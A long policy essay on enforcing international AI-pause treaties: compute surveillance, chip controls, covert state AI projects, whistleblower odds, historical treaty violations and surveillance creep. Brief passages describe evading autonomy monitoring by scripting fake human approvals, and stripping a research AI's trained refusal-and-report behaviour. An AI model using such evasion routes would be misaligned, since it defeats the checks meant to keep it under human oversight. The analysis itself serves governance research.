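The LessWrong critique objects that Plan A would let governments read AI traffic through optical taps, devices that copy the signals passing through a fibre-optic cable. Because Plan A also expects almost the whole economy to depend on AI, a government with the taps could see companies' product designs, politicians' campaign strategies and ordinary people's requests for advice. The critique compares this to giving the state physical access to every file on everyone's computer. Ramez Naam, a technologist whose comments appear in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the plan's controls violate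 at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches.

Plan A does include some privacy for consumers, in the form of zero data retention, which means that the AI company keeps no record of a conversation. According to the critique, the plan would cap the hardware available on these terms:

| Type of use | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
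| Consumer use with zero data retention | 100,000 |
| Use with "probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million |
| Use without zero data retention | 100 billion |

If all three caps were reached, only about one-millionth of the hardware would offer full privacy, and it would run comparatively weak models. By a rough calculation, 100,000 H100s running a model with 30 billion active parameters could process about 4,000 words a day for each person on Earth. That would allow a fair amount of conversation, but not nearly enough for everyone to have an AI that worked all day. People who wanted AI to do substantial work for them would mostly have to let the state see that work.

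According to the critique, governments could also easily drop the privacy rules. Plan A has elaborate measures to stop the United States and China from leaving the agreement on chips, but nothing similar to make them respect private conversations.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied in the comments that surveillance would probably be worse without Plan A. Under the plan, more companies in more countries would have advanced AI, and the public would see more of how developers train it and how governments regulate it. The member conceded that governments might adopt a more authoritarian version, but argued that this was equally true of the alternatives. The member also said that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger share of private use.

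Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote that the AI Futures Project's proposed monitoring was designed to catch countries that broke the agreement, not to prevent governments from abusing it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project answers that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would give the public and foreign governments the same view.

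Companies already monitor some conversations. Alexander writes that OpenAI banned a user over scenarios of gun violence, months before the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it.

However, the taps would still be a real change, because in this example OpenAI's staff had the data and the government did not. To get such records today, American officials usually have to demand them from a company, which can refuse and go to court. A government-controlled tap would remove that step. The project's reply is a good answer to people who would prefer an unregulated race, but not to someone who wants a treaty with less intrusive monitoring. The project also concedes that far more use could be private, which makes the tight caps hard to justify.

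Scher and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by leaving the use of existing models unrestricted, but a ban on autonomy would need something in between. Cloud companies could record how long each customer's AI worked without human input, how many copies ran at once and which outside services it contacted, but not what it wrote. If the pattern looked suspicious, officials could ask a judge for the contents, much as they now follow up on reports from banks. A determined user could write a program that posed as a person by clicking "approve" every few minutes, but officials could probably use the records to catch many businesses that broke the rules carelessly.

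### How long the method would last

Chip controls do not stop people from using their own computers to run model weights they have already downloaded. Those models will not become more capable by themselves, but people may find better scaffolding for them. A ban on training new open-weight models would slow the problem's growth, and cloud companies could refuse to run known models as agents, but neither measure would stop someone from running a small model on a good laptop.

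Consumer hardware is also a growing problem. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that some gaming chips can stand in for data-centre chips and are largely exempt from export controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, performs about a sixth as many operations per second as an H100 and cost $1,600 at its launch in 2022. About 100 of them would match 16 H100s in raw speed for roughly a third of the price, although they have less memory and slower connections.

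Under Plan A, governments would act if the world's consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current computing power, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present rates. They could then limit sales through a cap-and-trade system, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Neither measure would require monitoring people at home. But Scher and colleagues would leave clusters equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer unmonitored. If computing power continues to get 30% cheaper each year, the largest of these will cost about $14,000 in ten years instead of $500,000, and many more people could afford one.

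The most serious threat is more efficient algorithms. If 16 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their top speed, they could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a fifth of the amount that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, so algorithms would only have to become five times more efficient for an unmonitored cluster to produce what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces today. How soon that happened would depend on how far the treaty slowed research:

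| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until 16 H100s match today's 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until they match today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (the historical rate) | 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.3 times | 6 | 30 |
| 1.1 times | 17 | 82 |

These are rough estimates. A small cluster may not have enough memory to train a large model efficiently, and some improvements help only with very large runs. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A announcement claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depended on scale. If so, small clusters would improve more slowly than the table shows. But a single breakthrough could erase years of the margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

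The two plans differ on how to slow this progress. Scher and colleagues would forbid the research. Plan A would require companies to publish their methods, partly because they would then have less to gain from inventing new ones. A critic in the same discussion thought this would be disastrous, because someone might publish an algorithm that produced superhuman AI on modest hardware. The project's side replied that limiting what researchers may tell one another would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Forbidding the research seems more likely to keep chip controls useful for longer, but in the United States it would run into constitutional limits on censoring publication.

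Alexander accepts that chip controls would eventually fail. Once academic-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, he writes, a deal between countries that did not trust each other would be impossible, and stopping progress before then might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". He therefore wants to use the time chip controls provide to make AI safe within a decade or two.

Chip controls could remove most of authoritarian states' advantage in enforcing a ban on large training runs, for as long as the controls worked. At the limit set by Scher and colleagues, they might work for 6 to 17 years if the treaty slowed algorithmic progress to between 10% and 30% a year, but for less than two years if the treaty did not slow progress at all. A democracy could also enforce a ban on commercial agents in data centres if voters and judges accepted some monitoring of how people used them. Chip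 controls would remove almost none of the authoritarian advantage in enforcing a ban on private agents on small computers, even at the start.

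## Whether a state that can police its citizens will itself keep the treaty

Controls on chips and data centres work only if governments also obey them. A government could close every illegal AI company and still run a banned project in its own military laboratories.

A state's powers over private AI would help it hide a covert AI project of its own. An agency that keeps the national chip register is well placed to falsify it. Police who read messages to find illegal AI agents can also find an engineer trying to reach a foreign inspector, and a government that licenses AI researchers knows whom to recruit. Democracies would have some of these powers too. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably both build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders had.

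### What other states would observe

Other governments could not see a leader's intentions, so they would have to judge by what happened in the country. That would depend on how well the government policed its citizens as well as on whether it was honest.

| Domestic policing | If the government keeps the treaty | If the government runs a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Few private violations, regular prosecutions, inspectors admitted nearly everywhere | Few private violations, regular prosecutions, a few sites closed for "national security" |
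| Weak | Many private violations, public scandals, requests for foreign help | Many private violations, including some by companies that secretly work for the government |

Where policing is strong, an honest government and a cheating one look much alike to other states. Both prosecute private offenders, and both have military sites they want to keep closed. A weak but honest government would have a worse compliance record than a strong one that cheated, so other states might punish the wrong country. If they found an illegal laboratory, they might be unable to tell whether national leaders had ordered it or a provincial official had sheltered it.

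Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals see a 20% chance that the government of a well-policed state is cheating. A year without violations by private citizens should not change their estimate if such a year is equally likely under an honest government and a dishonest one. They would learn more from whether the government lets inspectors into sites the inspectors choose. If an honest government would grant this access 80% of the time and a cheating one 20% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 6% once the inspectors have been let in. An autocracy would therefore gain more trust from other states by opening its laboratories than by arresting hobbyists.

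### How a secret project gets exposed

A covert project needs staff, and any of them might reveal it. If each of n insiders has a chance q of exposing the project in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 1,000 insiders and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, P is 63%. If the chance is 0.01%, P falls to 10%.

| Insiders | Yearly chance per insider | Exposed within one year | Exposed within ten years |
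|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be exposed. At the lower rate, a project with 1,000 insiders is as likely to be exposed within ten years as it would be within one year at the higher rate. But the formula overstates the risk because it assumes that insiders act independently. If the police arrest one engineer for talking, the others may all become more careful. Many insiders also know only their own part of the work and could not show a foreign government that the project broke the treaty.

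An open society would usually have a higher q. An employee of a secret American laboratory could call a newspaper, hire a lawyer or leave the country without expecting the government to imprison their parents. In a closed society the state may control passports, monitor phones and punish relatives, and no independent newspaper could print the story. The gap varies, though. The American programme that collected phone records stayed largely hidden for years, although many officials and company employees knew about it.

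A state can also hide a program from the public without hiding it from a rival. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Most Americans learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already told Moscow a great deal about it. Under a treaty, a leak to the other side's intelligence service might be enough to reveal a violation.

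Foreign intelligence agencies can also find a project even if no insider reports it. If insiders have a 10% chance of exposing it each year and foreign agencies independently have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 28% in one year and 81% over five. Nuclear inspectors already depend on foreign intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how national agencies pass information from spies and satellites to international inspectors, who then investigate the suspect site. In 2009, for example, the American, British and French governments revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

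A strong police state is harder to spy on. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), which the CIA published, warns that counterintelligence services may use crime-prediction software to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their agents. It still predicts that human spies will become more important, because AI will fill other channels with disinformation and may undermine secure electronic communication.

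Intelligence agencies also raise false alarms. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because their agencies believed it had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators later found no stockpiles. An AI laboratory would leave less physical evidence than a weapons plant, so agencies could miss one that exists or suspect one that doesn't.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

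The Soviet Union showed that a strong police state can hide a large treaty violation for a long time. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officials presented as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. By his account, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of war.

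In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The following year the American government publicly raised the possibility that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but some prominent Western scientists found the official story plausible, and the convention had no inspectors to check it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to defect from the Soviet biological weapons programme, reached Britain only in October 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

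This history suggests that even the lower rate in the table may be too high for a closed society. If the programme averaged 30,000 workers over the 14 years between the convention's entry into force in 1975 and Pasechnik's defection, it had one senior defector in 420,000 person-years, a yearly rate of about 0.0002%. That is roughly 40 times lower than the 0.01% in the table. At that rate, a project with 1,000 insiders would have only about a 2% chance of being exposed by a defector in ten years. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single defection, most of the workers knew little about the whole programme, and Western agencies already had suspicions from satellite photographs and émigrés.

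Large structures were harder to conceal. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location that the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow. The Soviet government denied any violation for years before it admitted one in 1989. Under an AI treaty, a data centre would likewise be harder to hide than a research group, because a satellite can photograph a data centre, while a research group could work in any office.

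Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. A leader may therefore cheat because he assumes his rival is cheating. More openness by the rival could remove that motive, but only if the leader believed what he was shown.

### Democratic violations and withdrawals

Democratic governments have also broken treaties in secret. The United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994. From 2002 the CIA held prisoners in secret jails abroad and tortured some of them, while government lawyers argued that its methods were legal. A Senate investigation later counted at least 119 detainees. The *Washington Post* revealed the network of jails in November 2005, about three years after it began. Further investigations by the press, Congress and European courts made the violation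 much better known, but no senior official went to prison for it.

The CIA also kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered the destruction of such stocks in 1970, and Congress learned of it only in 1975. The amount was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, but the case shows that officials can ignore an order from their own president. To discourage this, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that leaders publicly declare covert AI work a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. It cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal role.

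A democracy can also leave a treaty. The United States gave six months' notice and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. *Introducing Plan A* cites the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years, as a warning of how quickly an AI agreement might fail. Autocracies withdraw too. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia suspended New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023.

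Open withdrawal at least gives other states time to respond. But if a ban has to last for decades, a democracy's partners must worry about every future election as well as what its current government might be hiding.

### Research on regime type and compliance

The nuclear record appears to favour democracies. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All the violations took place under authoritarian governments. (Romania's new government reported the breach itself after Ceaușescu fell.)

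The list overstates the difference, because some democracies could have nuclear weapons without cheating. The treaty allowed the United States, Britain and France to keep theirs, and India and Israel never joined. South Korea did join, and it was already a democracy when its scientists secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. It admitted this in 2004. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance.

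The political scientists Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found in 2014 that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader faces few checks even from his own party or army, were much more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes. Such leaders might therefore also be more likely to break an AI treaty than autocrats who need the support of other officials.

Research on other kinds of agreement is mixed on whether democracies keep their commitments better than other states. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break promises to their allies in wartime. A year later, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that democracies could be less reliable allies, partly because their governments and policies change more often. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries with a strong rule of law were better at keeping a promise to the International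 Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments, but that democracy did not by itself have the same effect.

Together, these studies give some reason to expect better compliance where courts, legislatures or colleagues can restrain a leader, although none of them concerns a technology that could be hidden on a few thousand chips. The same restraints make it slower for a democracy to search homes and seize computers, so they could make a state both weaker at domestic enforcement and more trustworthy as a treaty partner.

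### Why inspections can threaten the state they reassure

Even a government that intended to comply might refuse to let others check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are, and a rival could use that knowledge in an attack.

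After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors needed wide access to Iraq to find hidden weapons, but the same access could help the United States target Saddam Hussein's government. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, as newspapers reported in 1999. Saddam's resistance to inspectors looked like proof that he was hiding weapons, though he also had reason to fear for his survival.

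AI data centres would be difficult to inspect without exposing secrets, because the same chips can serve hospitals, banks, weapons designers and intelligence analysts. A foreign inspector who can confirm that no banned agent is running may also learn about a military program. Plan A considers having governments place their data centres where rivals could easily destroy them, but *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* warns that this could encourage sabotage or a first strike during a false alarm.

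The critique also argues that state capacity varies by task. China is good at directing companies and mobilising industry, but poorly suited to independent audits, honest disclosure of work linked to the military and credible limits on the Party's discretion. An enforcement advantage at home would thus do little to satisfy foreign inspectors.

Democracies also guard their secrets. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its biodefence programme and its companies' trade secrets.

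Technology might make the tradeoff easier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses large numbers of AI chips:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
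- national intelligence

Equipment vetted by both sides could analyse the data and report only whether the rules had been kept. However, methods that rely on devices still need considerable research, and a determined state could probably evade today's versions. Methods that rely on people are simpler and could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that tried to defeat them.

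### How much a state could hide

An AI project can be much smaller than the Soviet programme. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many of the people who build data centres and supply chips. If only the 287 could expose a project like GPT-4, the chance of exposure in a year would be 25% at the higher rate in the table and 3% at the lower one. If AI did nine-tenths of their work, leaving about 29 people, the chances would fall to 3% and 0.3%.

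Scher expects AI to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Copies of an AI system that does research have no families abroad and do not defect. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could train such systems to refuse and report banned work, but a state with its own copy could try to remove that training. Scher also reports that researchers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to develop around half of the innovations in two well-known models. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

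Turning research into a powerful model usually takes far more chips than the research itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as the number of chips needed for a violation fell, a treaty would become hardest to enforce against chips that a state had already hidden. Satellites may miss data centres that use less than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Those chips were not necessarily hidden, but they could easily include enough for a covert project.

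The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide from the United States under Plan A. It gives an 80% chance that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for later detection. If the chips were no more efficient than the H100, China would need about 150 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts. Newer chips would reduce that number, but the operation would still be large and involve many builders and suppliers who might talk.

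According to *Introducing Plan A*, a covert project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The Plan A scenario assumes a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of the roughly 200 million that would exist worldwide at the start of 2029. The forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. The estimates are therefore more useful as a guide to the size of the problem than as evidence that Plan A would solve it.

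In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal projects that Plan A allows. This is less reassuring for a ban, which would stop those legal projects. A hidden cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s might then run the most advanced AI in the world. However, its owner would struggle to replace chips as they wore out, and turning a secret AI into military power might require factories and weapons that other countries could see.

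### Protecting whistleblowers from their own state

An engineer has little reason to trust a promise of anonymity if her government monitors her phone and films the street outside her office. Encryption would not help if the police had already compromised her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that states periodically send relevant employees to a nearby building that foreign inspectors have secured. There, each employee could privately review their employer's claims about its work and say whether they were true. Every employee would stay for the same amount of time, so the government could not identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed.

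The government might leave important people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the names with publications and social media, and question the visitors about their supposed jobs. An impostor could also reveal the deception. These interviews would work best for declared laboratories, because inspectors cannot ask to meet the staff of a laboratory they do not know about.

Other states could start looking for an undeclared project by tracking experts and money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggests checking that they are not working on covert national projects. It also suggests looking for payments for chips, raw materials and data-centre parts. A leading researcher who suddenly stopped publishing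 and moved to a closed town would deserve attention, though she might be working on something secret but legal.

Rewards could raise the chance that an insider talks. Scher points to an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families, which would matter most in a closed society, but only if the relatives could get out. Money might attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that someone could confirm independently.

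Scher would sponsor research into better lie detectors for interviews with researchers and officials, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. Their caution seems justified under a treaty with authoritarian members, since a detector that exposes cheating officials could work just as well on whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues accept that these measures might fail against a state that divided the work into small parts and chose loyal staff. An autocracy that let its engineers speak privately to foreigners would also give up some of the control that makes domestic enforcement easy. Democracies would face a legal difficulty, because Americans could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them.

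### Whether leaders would want to cheat

A state's incentive to comply may weaken after it signs. Suppose China joins the treaty partly to keep access to chips and export markets, while it still depends on foreign technology. Ten years later its factories can make advanced chips in large numbers and its models are close to the best in the world. Its leaders decide they no longer need what the treaty gives them and start a covert project. The United States finds out and starts one too, and the treaty collapses. *A Narrow Path* deals with defection by national governments mainly in its second phase, after countries have set up their domestic controls. That may be too late to build in incentives to keep complying.

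The United States could defect for similar reasons, and sooner, because it already leads in AI and has less to lose from exclusion. Sanctions and trade benefits could make cheating less attractive to both countries, but they would have to keep mattering as each became more self-sufficient. According to the critique of Plan A, monitoring can reveal violations without giving a state a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology and relative power change. The critique proposes starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and letting states reverse their concessions. It reports that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gave Plan A roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

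Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more hopeful. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a leader who understood superintelligence would not cheat, because building it would kill him too. They say people who expect cheating imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They think the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would sincerely help enforce a treaty. They add that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies.

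This is a good argument about superintelligence, if leaders come to accept the danger. It is weaker for a ban on autonomous AI, which would also cover far less capable systems. A leader could believe that superintelligence would be suicidal and still want a secret agent that breaks into foreign networks or runs drones. He might think he could stop at a safe level, especially if he suspected that his rival was doing the same. North Korea's leaders avoided a nuclear war but still built the forbidden weapons, which supports this worry.

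Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on understanding, but they also want monitoring and, if a state presses ahead despite warnings, military force. They cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat of force would be much less credible against the United States, China or Russia, since an attack on any of them could start a nuclear war. The United States and China are also best placed to run a large covert project.

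An autocrat might have an extra reason to obey the ban, because a secret AI could help a general or a rival in his own party overthrow him. But he might also be slow to learn that his own secret AI project was dangerous, if the scientists running it were afraid to tell him.

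## Whether a treaty would legitimize surveillance

A government that kept its own laboratories within the rules could still use the treaty against its citizens. Police who wanted to read people's messages could say that the world had asked them to look for illegal AI. A treaty could legitimize surveillance in four ways that outsiders could check:

- Governments cite their treaty duties when they pass or defend surveillance laws at home.
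- Foreign governments criticise those laws less than they otherwise would.
- Richer states or international bodies supply surveillance equipment and training.
- The powers outlast the danger, or officials use them for something else.

Earlier international rules on terrorism, money laundering, cybercrime and chemical weapons also required governments to police people and companies at home. Their record is the best evidence available on whether a treaty would legitimize surveillance, although governments might have done much of the same policing without them.

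### Counter-terrorism laws after 2001

On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every member state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' money and punish terrorist acts severely. It left each state to decide what counted as terrorism. By 2012 more than 140 countries had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws, according to Human Rights Watch. The resolution can't account for all of these, because many governments feared attacks on their own countries and the United States was pressing its partners to act.

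In a 2007 comparison of developing countries, the political scientist Beth Whitaker found that some governments had used new counter-terrorism laws against opponents, while campaigners in more democratic states had blocked such laws. Kenya's government published a bill in 2003 but could not pass it over protests from lawyers and Muslim leaders, and parliament did not adopt a counter-terrorism law until 2012.

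The evidence on foreign criticism is mixed. In July 2019, 22 states wrote to the UN to criticise China's mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Another 37 replied with a letter praising China's counter-terrorism measures there. Many of the 37 had other reasons to please Beijing, such as loans and trade, but the shared duty to fight terrorism gave them a respectable reason to cite.

Air travel is a clear case of states passing on equipment. In December 2017 the Security Council required all states to develop systems for collecting airlines' passenger records. A UN programme now helps them do so and offers software called goTravel, which grew out of a system the Netherlands donated. The programme has thus made a democracy's surveillance tool available to governments with far weaker courts.

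Resolution 1373 has no expiry date and still binds every UN member. Officials have used counter-terrorism powers well beyond terrorism. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, reported in 2019 that about two-thirds of the relevant complaints UN experts had sent to governments since 2005 concerned security measures used against civil society. Organised groups are better at getting complaints to the UN than ordinary suspects are, so this figure probably exaggerates civil society's share of the victims.

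### Money-laundering rules and civil society

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing in 2001. Its rules are not a treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are wary of doing business there. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries became more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF rules.

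One FATF rule required governments to stop terrorists from abusing non-profit groups. In December 2020, weeks before an election, Ugandan officials froze the bank accounts of several civil society groups on suspicion of financing terrorism, then released the money after the vote. In India, Amnesty International counted more than 20,600 groups that had lost their licences to receive foreign donations in the ten years to 2023, and it accused the government of exploiting the FATF's standards. But India has restricted foreign donations since 1976, so the standards can at most have given it another justification.

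Nicaragua's government had closed more than 3,000 non-profit groups by the end of 2022. In June of that year, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) said it was strongly concerned that Nicaragua was misapplying its standards to suppress them. In October it took Nicaragua off its list of countries under increased monitoring anyway, because the government had completed the agreed improvements to its financial controls. The FATF was checking mainly whether the controls existed. It tried to correct the problem in 2023 by rewriting its rule on non-profits to require narrower measures based on actual risk. An AI treaty body that judged countries by how many illegal agents they found could similarly reward a government that searched its critics' computers.

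### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The newest precedent, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, has not taken effect. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025 (VietnamPlus, *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*). By early November 2026, 95 had signed and three had ratified it (Diario Libre, *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito*, 2026). It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification (UN Treaty Collection, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*), so it may not take effect for years.

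The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, which are all autocracies. Many democracies have signed, including Britain, France and Germany, and the database records India and Norway signing on 25 September 2026. The United States had not signed by then.

The UN General Assembly's *Draft United Nations convention against cybercrime* (2024), the final negotiated text, requires states to criminalise acts such as hacking and online fraud, and to give police powers to obtain stored data and, for serious offences, to intercept communications. Police may use many of these powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime. A state can also accept the powers while declining some of the offences that helped to justify them. Qatar, for example, has refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material,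 grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

There are early signs of all four effects. Vietnam's state news agency presents the convention as a legal basis for investigating cybercrime and maintaining social order, and as a reason to change domestic law. However, Vietnam passed a strict cybersecurity law in 2018, before negotiations began.

Ratification has also brought Vietnam some praise, though that doesn't mean anyone has stopped criticising it. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* quotes a professor in Japan who says the country wants to show that it is a reliable partner. A dispute over the convention's future meetings is more worrying. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that states disagree about how far outside groups may take part, and that proposals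 under discussion would restrict references to particular countries. If those proposals succeed, a human rights group at a meeting to review how the convention is working might be unable to name a government that was using it against journalists.

The convention includes help with enforcement. One chapter covers technical assistance to developing countries, and the UN's crime office supports states with ratification and law reform, according to La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*. Much of this should be useful against ransomware gangs, but officers who learn to extract evidence from a criminal's phone can use the same skill on a blogger's phone.

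Some governments are already trying to widen the convention. Russia originally wanted it to cover "extremism" and "subversion" but got a narrower text, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*. In 2026 Russia proposed an additional protocol that would cover extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, and would expand electronic surveillance and undercover work online. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and Britain wants states to show first that existing agreements leave a gap. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, describes a UN meeting planned for January as another chance for Russia to advance its agenda of controlling information.

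These are only proposals so far, and Russia's first attempt largely failed, but they show how a treaty on autonomous AI might expand. A government that already regards AI-written criticism as dangerous could ask the treaty's standing conference to add it to the list of banned activities.

### Inspection without repression

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, has required intrusive inspections since 1997 without any visible spread of repression. Its inspectors have made several thousand visits to industrial plants. Each state must also make it a crime for anyone on its territory to develop or use chemical weapons. Nobody seems to have studied systematically whether governments have abused these laws, but no pattern like the ones in Uganda or Nicaragua has come to light.

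This is probably largely because of what inspectors look at. They visit factories, check for listed chemicals and compare quantities with the owner's records. Under the convention, they must collect only the information they need and protect companies' secrets. Knowing how much of a solvent a factory holds gives a government little power over journalists. Governments can still stretch the law, as American prosecutors did when they used it against Carol Anne Bond for an ordinary poisoning, but an independent court stopped them.

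A treaty on AI could follow either pattern. Rules about large clusters of chips would resemble those for chemical plants. A general duty to prevent autonomous AI, with each state deciding what counts as autonomous, would be closer to Resolution 1373. Under that duty, police could seize almost any modern laptop on suspicion that it had run an agent.

### The argument about permanent tyranny

Some AI researchers fear that enforcing a global pause could lead to permanent global tyranny, which would be much worse than a few abused laws. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a worldwide pause would probably fail, and that the institutions needed to make it succeed would raise that risk. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the argument more fully in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023).

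Barnett begins with tax havens, which have survived governments' repeated attempts to eliminate them because a country can profit from being one. Advanced AI would be far more profitable, so he thinks stopping every country from developing it for long would probably take a world government.

That government would eventually have to watch individuals too. Barnett thinks that about 10²⁴ FLOP should one day be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing cost around $1 million when he wrote, and Scher and colleagues would ban training at the same level. The price of computation has halved every two to three years. At that rate, if a ban made hardware 11 times more expensive, prices would return to their original level in seven to ten years. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and shared ideas, so preventing them would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.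 Barnett concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he calls this uncertain.

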